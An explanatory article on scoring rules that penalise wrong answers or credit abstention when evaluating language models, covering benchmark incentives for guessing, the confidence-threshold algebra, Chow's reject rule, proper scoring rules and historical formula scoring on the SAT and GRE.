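# Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers and credit abstention in the evaluation of language models

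## Why scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing

Developers compare language models largely by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the replies. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct reply and nothing for any other, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and a model loses nothing by guessing. Threshold scoring rules deduct points for wrong answers or give partial credit for declining to answer. The size of the deduction or credit determines how likely an answer must be to be right before giving it yields a higher expected score than declining. Several national exams have used such rules.

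Much of the recent interest in applying them to language models goes back to a single preprint. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that models go on making things up partly because the usual marking rewards it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, then revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. (Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose models supply several of the examples.)

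### Marking, abstention and calibration

A program can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing letters, and a coding task by running the code against tests. Free-text answers need more judgement, so many benchmarks use a second language model to mark them, for instance by checking whether 1.5 and 3/2 are the same number.

SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with one indisputable answer. A grader model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. When the researchers checked 300 graded replies by hand, they disagreed with the grader on two. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil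 van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look it up online.

An abstention is a reply that declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's post about the preprint, defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement that a model makes with confidence. On short-answer benchmarks, people usually take the share of wrong answers as the hallucination rate. This measure is a little rough because it counts hesitant wrong answers the same as confident ones.

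Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so abstentions count as failures. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers at all. Accuracy divided by coverage gives the accuracy on answered questions. In the original SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions and got 38% of the whole set right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65% and got 29% of the whole set right. On the questions each model answered, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o about 38%. GPT-4o leads by nine points on overall accuracy, but we can't tell from accuracy alone how much of that lead comes from knowledge and how much from readiness to guess.

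The expected score of an answering strategy is its average score over many questions of the same kind, calculated by multiplying the chance of each outcome by its points and adding the results. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues asked several models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that all of them overstated it, though the larger models did so less than the smaller ones. A model needs an estimate of its chance of being right to decide sensibly whether to answer, except under right-or-wrong marking, where the best decision is always to answer.

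### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for the birthday of someone it has no information about. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 0.0027 points, while "I don't know" scores 0. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would earn about 27 points and give about 9,973 false birthdays, while a model that admits ignorance would earn nothing. The accuracy score shows the 27 points but not the false birthdays. The gap is much wider when there are fewer possible answers. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that a blind guess among four options averages 0.25 on MMLU and HellaSwag, two older multiple-choice benchmarks.

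Real models sometimes behave like the guesser. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The preprint and the *Nature* article both generalise the birthday case in a short result, Observation 1. Take a question $c$ with a finite set $R_c$ of plausible replies, some of which, the subset $A_c$, are abstentions. A binary grader $g_c$ gives every reply either 1 or 0, and gives every abstention 0. The test-taker doesn't know the answer key, so its uncertainty takes the form of a probability distribution $\rho_c$ over the possible graders. Then, whatever that distribution is,

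$$A_c \cap \arg\max_{r \in R_c} \; \mathbb{E}_{g_c \sim \rho_c}[g_c(r)] = \emptyset .$$

In words: no abstention is ever among the replies with the highest expected score.

The proof takes a few lines. Every possible answer key awards a point to at least one reply, and that reply can't be an abstention. So if one adds up, over all the replies, the probability that each is correct, the total comes to at least 1. Finitely many probabilities with a total of at least 1 cannot all be zero. Some reply therefore has a positive chance of being right, hence a positive expected score, while every abstention has an expected score of exactly 0. (The same sum gives a little more. If there are $n$ replies other than abstentions, the best of them has a chance of at least $1/n$, which for birthdays is the 1 in 365 again.)

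The result holds whatever the model believes, whether or not it is calibrated, and however it works inside. It also holds for a model with web search when the search turns up nothing. It does require that the test-taker knows the marking is right-or-wrong, that abstentions score 0 under every possible key, and that some substantive answer earns the point. The last condition fails for some questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, where "unknown" is the listed correct answer. One such question asks who planted a bomb when the text mentions only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. If no answer to a question can earn the point, guessing and abstaining score the same.

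For open-ended tasks, the advantage of guessing can also be very small. Ravikumar separates multiple choice, where even a model with no relevant knowledge gains by guessing, from tasks such as writing code, where the model gains only if it does at least slightly better than noise. A blind attempt at a software patch has almost no chance of passing the tests, but it loses no points if it fails, which is enough for the argument to hold.

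### How ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Observation 1 would matter little in practice if few benchmarks used binary grading. To check how common it is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations used by four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Two of these leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, collect existing benchmarks and have three in common. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are benchmarks with their own leaderboards.

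| Benchmark | Task | Marking | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | multiple choice, right or wrong | none |
| MMLU-Pro | questions across many subjects | multiple choice, right or wrong | none |
| IFEval | following written instructions | several right-or-wrong checks, combined | none |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad mathematics | match with reference answer | none |
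| WildBench | real user requests | model grader, 10-point scale | partial |
| BBH | 23 hard reasoning tasks | multiple choice or exact match | none |
| MATH (level 5) | competition mathematics | match with reference answer | none |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning | multiple choice, right or wrong | none |
| SWE-bench | repairing real software | patch passes tests or fails | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in dozens of fields | multiple choice or match with reference answer | none |

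Nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, where a grader model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, the scores for a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way. A fair reply with some problems, which can include hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. So an abstention can earn some credit on WildBench, but a helpful-looking answer with invented facts may well earn more.

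Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, computed from the confidence levels that models output with their answers. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a substitute, because a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers chose which leaderboards to draw from. HELM contains hundreds of tests, a fraction of which do allow "I don't know". But the selection doesn't look skewed, since OpenAI and Google featured several of the same benchmarks in their reports on new models at the time. Ravikumar looked at a different list (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) and found that none of the four gave credit for abstaining. Those four date from 2019 to 2021, and his description of them as the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards seems out of date, since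 top models had come close to full marks on many such tests before Humanity's Last Exam appeared. His list does suggest that the convention is old and carried over to newer, harder benchmarks.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates the consequence with two of its small models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three columns of figures below come from the post, and the rest are calculated from them. The last column shows the total score per 100 questions after deducting one point for each error.

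| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

Per 100 questions, o4-mini gives 24 correct answers and gpt-5-thinking-mini gives 22, but o4-mini also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, 75 to 26. If each error loses a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini leads by 47 points. A much smaller deduction would also put it ahead. If an error deducts $L$ points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher when $22 - 26L$ exceeds $24 - 75L$, that is, when $L$ is greater than 2/49, or about 0.04, so on these figures o4-mini is preferable only if wrong answers are considered almost harmless.

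Both totals are negative, so a model that declined every question would beat both models with a score of 0. The totals partly reflect how SimpleQA's questions were chosen. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four replies from earlier OpenAI models got it wrong, so the error rates here are far from what a user would see on everyday questions.

The pattern held when the researchers reran the comparison for the *Nature* article. Kalai and colleagues report 16.0% correct, 20.8% wrong and 63.2% unanswered for GPT-5-mini, against 20.6%, 76.8% and 2.6% for o4-mini. o4-mini's lead in accuracy grows from 2 to 4.6 percentage points, and the deduction needed to reverse the order rises to about 0.08 points per error, which is still tiny. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives o4-mini 23.4% correct and 75.0% wrong without web browsing, so at least its error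 rate seems stable across runs.

OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Scoring by accuracy also ranks a correct answer highest, but it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score.

### How scores shape the models

A crude benchmark score is more than a nuisance because developers use benchmarks to build models as well as to describe finished ones. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers in effect use scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, and to decide which model to release.

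Hallucinations first arise during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that some errors are to be expected at this stage even if the text contains none. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but no pattern lets it work out a birthday that appears only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the paper's theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training is supposed to remove such errors, and many known methods reduce them, so it matters which methods developers keep.

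The *Nature* article tests this on a deliberately simple method. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, the same model then judges whether the two answers agree, and if they don't, it abstains. Applied to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary prompts, the method cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by about a third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, by between 3 and 13 percentage points. Some loss was bound to happen: turning an answer into an abstention can never add a correct answer, and now and then it throws one away. With one point off per error, all four models improve, GPT-5 most of all, from an average of 0.05 points per question to 0.28. A team that selects methods by accuracy would discard this one, and a team that charges for errors would adopt it. (The article's own remedy goes a step further and states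 the scoring rule in the question, so that the model can take it into account.)

Ravikumar distinguishes this selection of models and methods from a more direct route, in which developers train models on a benchmark's questions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward is 1 for the correct number on a GSM8K maths problem and 0 otherwise, abstaining never earns a reward, so training never strengthens it.

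It is harder to say how strong this pressure is in practice. Kalai and colleagues show that scoring by accuracy would penalise a sensible method, but not that any laboratory dropped one for that reason. OpenAI itself says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. There is also evidence against a strong pressure. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, under much the same scoreboards, and OpenAI released its small GPT-5 model even though o4-mini beat it on SimpleQA accuracy. Developers evidently give weight to other things too, but they have not eliminated hallucinations. On *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it.

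## How a penalty for errors sets a confidence threshold

The one-point penalty for each wrong answer in the comparison of o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini was arbitrary. A larger penalty would make sense where mistakes do real harm, and a smaller one where a rough guess still helps. The right size depends on how confident a model should be before it answers, and can be calculated from that confidence level with simple algebra.

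### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, where $L$ is the error penalty. A model has settled on its best candidate answer, which has a probability $p$ of being correct. If it gives that answer, it earns 1 point with probability $p$ and loses $L$ points with probability $1-p$, so its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p) = (1+L)\,p - L .$$

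Abstaining scores exactly 0. Answering is therefore better on average when $(1+L)\,p$ is greater than $L$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t .$$

The number $t$ is the threshold. If $p$ equals $t$, answering and abstaining have the same expected score and the choice between them makes no difference. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t},$$

so an evaluator can choose a threshold first and work out the penalty that produces it.

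The penalty is also the number of correct answers needed to offset one wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a model breaks even when it gets three out of four answers right, or 75%. The table shows the expected score of two sample answers at each of four thresholds.

| Threshold $t$ | Error penalty $L$ | Expected score of an answer with $p = 0.6$ | Expected score of an answer with $p = 0.8$ |
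|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, where any chance of being right justifies an answer. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 1, from 19 points at 0.95 to 99 at 0.99, and no finite penalty gives a threshold of 1.

In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the formula $t/(1-t)$ correctly but misprint the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2. It should be 3, as in the *Nature* article. If someone copied the misprint into a prompt, the penalty of 2 would produce a threshold of two thirds instead of the stated 0.75. A model that was 70% sure would then be told to abstain, although answering would earn it 0.1 points on average.

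Small penalties can have no effect at all on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the likeliest one always has at least a 1 in 4 chance of being right, so a threshold below 0.25, or a penalty below 1/3, never makes abstaining the better choice. (Formula scoring, which several exams have used, sets the penalty at exactly this break-even point.)

### Any three payoffs

The values 1, 0 and $-L$ are only a convenient choice. Let a correct answer earn $a$ points, an abstention $b$ and a wrong answer $d$. Answering is better when $pa + (1-p)d$ exceeds $b$, which gives

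$$t = \frac{b-d}{a-d} .$$

The confidence threshold is the difference between the scores for abstaining and for an error, divided by the difference between the scores for a correct answer and for an error. For example, if a correct answer scores 4, abstaining 0 and an error −1, the threshold is 1/5.

Researchers in pattern recognition usually write the same formula with costs instead of points. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, take how much more abstaining costs than a correct answer and divide it by how much more an error costs than a correct answer. This ratio is the highest chance of error at which answering is still worthwhile, so it equals $1-t$.

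The formula makes sense only if an error is penalised more than an abstention, and an abstention more than a correct answer. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) states this condition. If an abstention scores no better than an error, the threshold is zero or negative, and answering is never worse than abstaining.

WildBench seems to fail this condition. If it gives 3.5 points to an abstention, 5.5 to a fair reply with some invented facts and 9 to a good reply, the confidence threshold is $(3.5-5.5)/(9-5.5)$, or about −0.6, so the partial credit gives a model no reason to abstain.

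### The same rule as a penalty or a credit

An evaluator can also discourage guessing without negative scores, by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and part of a point for abstaining. In the general formula, $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, so the threshold is $b$, the credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, an answer is worth giving when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

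This is the penalty rule on a different scale. Subtract $t$ from each score and divide by $1-t$: a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention goes from $t$ to 0, and a wrong answer goes from 0 to $-t/(1-t)$, which is $-L$. If $U$ is a model's average score per question on the penalty scale and $R$ its average on the credit scale, then

$$R = t + (1-t)\,U .$$

Multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding the same constant can't change which reply has the highest expected score, or which of two models scores higher on the same questions at the same threshold.

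Converting scores from the penalty scale to the credit scale changes the zero point. A model that declines every question scores 0 on the penalty scale and $t$ on the credit scale, so at a threshold of 0.9, a credit-scale score of 0.8 looks high but is worse than declining every question. The conversion also shrinks the differences between scores. At the same threshold, a lead of half a point per question on the penalty scale becomes a lead of 0.05 on the credit scale. Credit-scale scores always lie between 0 and 1, while penalty-scale scores can fall as low as $-L$.

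The preprint proposed telling models about a penalty for wrong answers. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues mainly told models about a credit for abstaining instead, because they thought its incentives were easier to understand. They report that a small test with the penalty wording suggested similar performance. The best policy is mathematically the same under both wordings, but whether people or models behave the same way under both is an empirical question.

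The credit scale gives a simple expression for how much a model gains over abstaining every time. Let $k$ be its coverage and $a$ now stand for its accuracy on answered questions. It earns $a$ points on average for each question it answers and $t$ for each question it declines, so $R = ka + (1-k)t$. Subtracting the always-abstain baseline leaves

$$R - t = k\,(a - t) .$$

The gain is coverage times the amount by which accuracy on answered questions exceeds the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses this expression to compare open models with the baseline. On the penalty scale, the gain is $1/(1-t)$ times as large.

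According to OpenAI's figures, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the SimpleQA questions and was right on 46% of those, just short of a threshold of 0.5. Its gain is about $0.48 \times (0.46 - 0.5)$, or −0.02 points per question. Dividing by 0.5 gives −0.04 on the penalty scale, the same −4 per 100 questions as before.

On the credit scale, one model's lead over another is the difference in their accuracy minus $t$ times the difference in their coverage. The model that answers more questions therefore leads only if the ratio of its extra correct answers to its extra answers exceeds $t$. When o4-mini is compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini, that ratio is only 2 to 51, which is why such a small penalty was enough to reverse their order.

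### Ten questions at four thresholds

Suppose a model is given ten questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on four of them, 60% on three and 20% on the other three. The model's confidence in each answer equals the chance that the answer is right.

If the model answers every question, its expected result is $4 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.2 = 6.2$ correct answers and 3.8 errors. Its expected total is $6.2 - 3.8 = 2.4$ points with a penalty of 1, and $6.2 - 34.2 = -28$ points with a penalty of 9. A model that follows the threshold answers only the questions on which its chance of being right exceeds $t$. At a threshold of 0.5, it skips the three hardest questions, and its expected result is 5.6 correct answers and 1.4 errors, for a total of $5.6 - 1.4 = 4.2$ points. The totals in this table are averages over many repetitions of the test.

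| Threshold | Always answering, penalty scale | Questions answered when following the threshold | Following the threshold, penalty scale | Following the threshold, credit scale | Always abstaining, credit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 7 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | −5.2 | 4 | 3.2 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | −28.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

A model that follows the threshold and knows its own chances never has a negative expected score on the penalty scale, because it answers only when it expects to gain. A negative average on a long test is therefore a sign of overconfidence or of disregard for the rule. A positive average is weaker evidence of good judgement. At a threshold of 0.5, the model that always answers still scores 2.4, even though it attempts three questions that it should decline. (On a test as short as this one, luck also plays a part: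 at a threshold of 0.9, even the ideal model makes an error, and ends up below zero, nearly one time in five.)

As the threshold rises from 0 to 0.9, the ideal model's total falls from 6.2 to 2.0 on the penalty scale and rises from 6.2 to 9.2 on the credit scale, even though its knowledge does not change. Models' scores are therefore directly comparable only at the same threshold.

Because the conversion between the scales depends on $t$, the two scales can rank strategies differently when an evaluator averages over several thresholds. Across the four thresholds here, always answering averages −6.15 points on the penalty scale and always abstaining averages 0, so abstaining looks better. On the credit scale, always answering earns 6.2 at every threshold and always abstaining averages about 5.4, so answering looks better. The results differ because the penalty scale gives far more weight to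 errors at high thresholds. An evaluator who publishes a single average has to choose between the two weightings.

This example assumes that the model's estimates of its chances are exact, which is not true of real models. Suppose instead that it estimates a 95% chance on the three questions where its real chance is 60%. At thresholds of 0 and 0.5, the error does not change its score, since it should answer those questions anyway. At 0.75, its penalty-scale total drops from 3.2 to 1.4, and at 0.9 from 2.0 to −7.0. Even a badly miscalibrated model can score well at some thresholds, because a wrong estimate lowers the expected score only if it and the true chance $p$ are on opposite sides of the threshold $t$. The expected loss is then $|p - t|$ per question on the credit scale.

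### Chow's reject rule

The threshold rule is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues call error penalties a classic approach and cite C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which set out the mathematics for pattern recognition. A pattern-recognition machine, such as one that reads printed characters, assigns each input to one of several classes. Chow also allowed the machine to "reject" an input, meaning that it makes no decision.

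Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule for two classes. The machine calculates the probability of each class from its observations, picks the more probable one, and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold. The relative penalties for errors and rejections determine the threshold. This is the rule derived above, with classes in place of answers. A language model has far more possible answers to choose from, but the decision has the same two steps.

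Chow also showed how errors and rejections trade off. As the threshold rises, the machine rejects more inputs and makes fewer errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies Chow's result to quantum measurements, explains that the slope of this tradeoff curve equals the highest chance of error that the machine accepts, which is $1-t$ in the notation here. This is because a slight rise in the threshold removes only answers with confidence of about $t$. Each of these has a chance $1-t$ of being wrong, so each extra abstention prevents $1-t$ errors on average. In the ten-question example, the model drops three questions as the threshold passes 0.6 and avoids 1.2 expected errors, or 0.4 per question.

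The expected number of errors can therefore be calculated from the pattern of abstentions alone. An evaluator gradually raises the threshold from its current level to 1 and, each time the model drops a question, adds the value of $1-t$ at that point. Starting from 0.5 in the example, the sum is $3 \times 0.4 + 4 \times 0.05 = 1.4$, as before. In principle, this method could estimate a model's error rate without an answer key, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If they are not, the gap between the estimate and the real error rate measures how far off they are.

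Hellman and Raviv derive a limit on how often a machine should abstain. Under the optimal rule, the chance of error on every rejected input is at least $1-t$. So a machine that would have an error rate of $e$ if it never abstained should reject at most a share $e/(1-t)$ of its inputs. Their proof is for two classes, but the same reasoning holds for any number of possible answers. A model that would get 10% of questions wrong if it answered them all should decline at most 20% of them at a threshold of 0.5, and at most 40% at 0.75. If it declines more, it is withholding answers that would have raised its score. Error penalties are usually meant to catch overconfidence, but a model can also lose points under them by abstaining too often.

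Someone who uses a model may find it hard to put a price on errors and abstentions, and easier to ask for a certain accuracy or a certain coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compared three goals:

- minimise the total cost, given a price for errors and a price for abstentions (Chow's version);
- answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate on answered questions below a limit;
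- keep that error rate as low as possible while answering at least a given share of the questions.

They proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to rank the questions by expected loss, answer those below a cut-off and decline those above it. The cut-off depends only on the penalties for errors and abstentions in Chow's version, but it also depends on how hard the questions are in the other two.

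This helps with a common confusion. A threshold of 0.9 is not the same as a target of 90% accuracy on answered questions, because the threshold applies to each answer separately and the target applies to their average. The model in the example is 95% accurate on the questions it answers at a threshold of 0.9. If the target were 90%, it could afford some of the 60% questions as well, since the four safe answers would make up for them. (It would answer each of the three with a probability of 2/9. Franc and colleagues show that the best strategy sometimes needs this kind of randomisation for questions that fall exactly on the cut-off.)

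Chow assumed that all errors are equally bad, and the threshold rules for language models penalise them equally. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample: overstating how many people a lift can carry, on a sign, is worse than most mistakes. Suppose a correct figure earns 1 point, a figure that is too low loses 1 and a figure that is too high loses 9. A model is 85% sure of its figure. If the other 15% is the chance that the figure is too low, answering earns 0.7 points on average. If it is the chance that the figure is too high, answering loses 0.5 on average, so the model should abstain even though it is just as confident. Franc and colleagues use a more general rule that covers such cases, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available answer is greater than the loss from abstaining.

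In practice, the more serious limitation is that Chow's rule needs the true probabilities. Guan and colleagues point out that these are never known exactly, so real systems use estimates, and the quality of the estimates strongly affects the results. A threshold rule rewards a model for using whatever information it has about its own reliability, but can't provide that information.

### From thresholds to the Brier score

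To follow the rule, a model only has to determine whether its probability of being correct is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. The drawback for an evaluator is that one decision at one threshold reveals very little about the model's confidence. If the model follows the rule, an answer at a threshold of 0.8 shows only that it puts its chance of being correct above 0.8.

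Repeating the question at other thresholds gives a narrower range for the model's estimate of its chance of being right. If a model answers at 0.75 and declines at 0.9, its estimate lies between the two. As Moon notes, a model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold must also decline it at every higher one. The 2025 preprint defines behavioural calibration as answering exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, at every threshold.

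With enough thresholds, the scores depend on the model's exact probability, and threshold scoring becomes a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the Brier score is $(1 - 0.7)^2 = 0.09$.

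To see the connection, take a question on which the model has one candidate answer and believes that it has a chance $q$ of being right. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is in fact right and 0 if it is wrong. On the credit scale, the model answers at every threshold below $q$ and scores $y$ each time. At every threshold above $q$ it abstains and scores $t$. Its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

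$$\int_0^q y\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qy + \frac{1-q^2}{2} .$$

Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, $y^2 = y$, and so $(y-q)^2 = y - 2qy + q^2$. Rearranging this gives $qy - q^2/2 = y/2 - (y-q)^2/2$, and the average score becomes

$$\frac{1+y}{2} - \frac{(y-q)^2}{2} .$$

The first part depends only on whether the candidate answer is right. The second part is half the Brier score of the model's belief.

A direct calculation also shows why accurate beliefs score best. Suppose an answer's true chance of being correct is $p$, but the model acts as if it were $q$. The model makes the wrong decision only at thresholds $t$ between $p$ and $q$, and each wrong decision loses $|p-t|$ points on average. Adding up these losses over the interval gives $(p-q)^2/2$, which is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. In the ten-question example, a model with accurate beliefs averages about 7.4 points over all thresholds. Always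 answering, which is equivalent to always acting on a belief of 1, averages 6.2, and always abstaining averages 5.

The correctness term matters because a model chooses the answer on which its confidence is scored, whereas a weather forecaster can't influence whether it rains. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Humanity's Last Exam's calibration measure has the same loophole. Under the average threshold score, that strategy earns 0.5, while a correct answer with full confidence earns 1. If the model's stated confidence matches the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, its expected score is $(1+p^2)/2$. This increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

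The Brier score comes from giving every threshold equal weight on the credit scale. Other weights give other proper scoring rules. For example, averaging over all thresholds on the penalty scale gives an answer held with confidence $q$ a score of $q$ if it is right and $q + \ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. This rule is much harsher. A wrong answer held with 99% confidence scores about −3.6, and the score falls without limit as confidence approaches 100%, whereas the lowest possible average on the credit scale is 0. The penalty and credit scales lead to the same best decision at any one threshold, but averaging over thresholds gives a different proper scoring rule for each.

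Proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of elementary scores, each with a single threshold, a result Moon credits to Schervish (1989) and to Ehm and colleagues (2016). Moon notes that the penalty-scale score is one of these elementary scores, apart from its scaling and a term that depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, the 2015 preprint of Ehm and colleagues' paper, extends the idea from probabilities to other kinds of forecast.

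It also recommends plotting the average elementary score against the threshold, in a chart it calls a Murphy diagram. Weather researchers had drawn similar charts since the 1950s. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which adapts the method to forecasts of financial risk, explains that the diagram's main use is to show whether one forecast does better than another at every threshold. If it does, it also does better under every scoring rule in the family, so nobody needs to argue about which rule to choose.

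The same kind of chart works for the ten-question example. On the credit scale, always answering is a flat line at 0.62 points per question, and always abstaining is a diagonal that rises from 0 to 1. The lines cross at a threshold of 0.62, so neither policy is better at every threshold. A model that follows the threshold never scores below either policy. A benchmark with a single threshold measures one point on each line, so two benchmarks with thresholds on opposite sides of 0.62 would rank the two policies in opposite orders.

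## Guessing penalties in the SAT, the GRE and other exams

A candidate who knows nothing can still get some answers right on a multiple-choice exam by guessing. Long before language models, examiners usually corrected for this with formula scoring, which subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. The College Board, the American non-profit behind the SAT and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, used it for decades, as did the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE for applicants to graduate schools. Both have since switched to number-right scoring, which counts only correct answers. Exam penalties follow the same algebra as threshold rules for language models, but most were much smaller and had a different purpose.

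### Correcting for chance

Suppose each question has $k$ options, and a candidate gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong. The formula score is

$$S = R - \frac{W}{k-1},$$

and blanks count for nothing. The divisor $k-1$ comes from a crude model of exam-taking, in which a candidate either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If she knows $K$ answers and guesses on $G$ other questions, she gets $G/k$ of the guesses right on average and $G(k-1)/k$ wrong. Dividing the wrong answers by $k-1$ gives $G/k$, which is also the expected number of lucky hits. Subtracting it leaves $K$, the number she really knew.

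For example, a candidate might know 60 answers on a 100-question test with five options per question and guess the other 40. She can expect 68 right and 32 wrong, for a corrected score of $68 - 32/4 = 60$. Random guessing produces about one right answer for every four wrong ones, so the examiner deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. The correction works only on average, and about one such candidate in three would score more than 3 points above or below 60.

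In the notation for threshold rules, the error penalty is $L = 1/(k-1)$, and the threshold is

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L} = \frac{1}{k},$$

exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. On a five-option test, an error costs a quarter of a point and the threshold is 0.2. A blind guess is worth $0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0$. If the candidate can rule out one option and picks at random among the other four, the guess is worth $0.25 - 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ points. With three options left it is worth about 0.17, and with two left 0.375.

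A candidate who judges her own chances correctly therefore never does better by leaving a blank, since her favourite option is at least as likely to be right as a blind guess. "Guessing penalty" is a slightly misleading name for a rule that makes blind guessing worthless on average and still rewards any guess based on partial knowledge. The people it really hurts are those with a misconception, whose favourite option is right less often than chance. (Writers of multiple-choice questions try to include wrong options that attract such people.)

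The conversion between the penalty and credit scales works here too, with a credit of $1/k$ of a point for each blank. On a test of $N$ questions with $B$ blanks, it gives

$$S = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(R + \frac{B}{k}\right) - \frac{N}{k-1} .$$

If nobody leaves a blank, $B$ is zero for everyone, and the formula score is an increasing linear function of the number of right answers. Formula scoring can therefore change the ranking only if some candidates leave questions unanswered.

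### From the Army tests to the SAT

Formula scoring is about as old as mass multiple-choice testing. In 1917 the United States Army began giving recruits the Alpha test, and scored some of its two-choice parts as the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. This is the formula with $k = 2$, where each error cancels a right answer and the threshold is 0.5. Teachers soon adopted the same rule for true-false quizzes. Later writers usually trace the general formula to papers by the psychologists L. L. Thurstone (1919) and Karl Holzinger (1924).

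The largest American testing programmes used a guessing penalty for much of the twentieth century. *The College Board Admissions Testing Program* (Angoff, 1971), a technical report on the SAT and the subject-based Achievement Tests, describes the raw score as the number of right answers minus a fraction of the number of wrong ones. The College Board then converted the raw score to a scale from 200 to 800, so candidates knew about the quarter-point deductions but never saw them directly.

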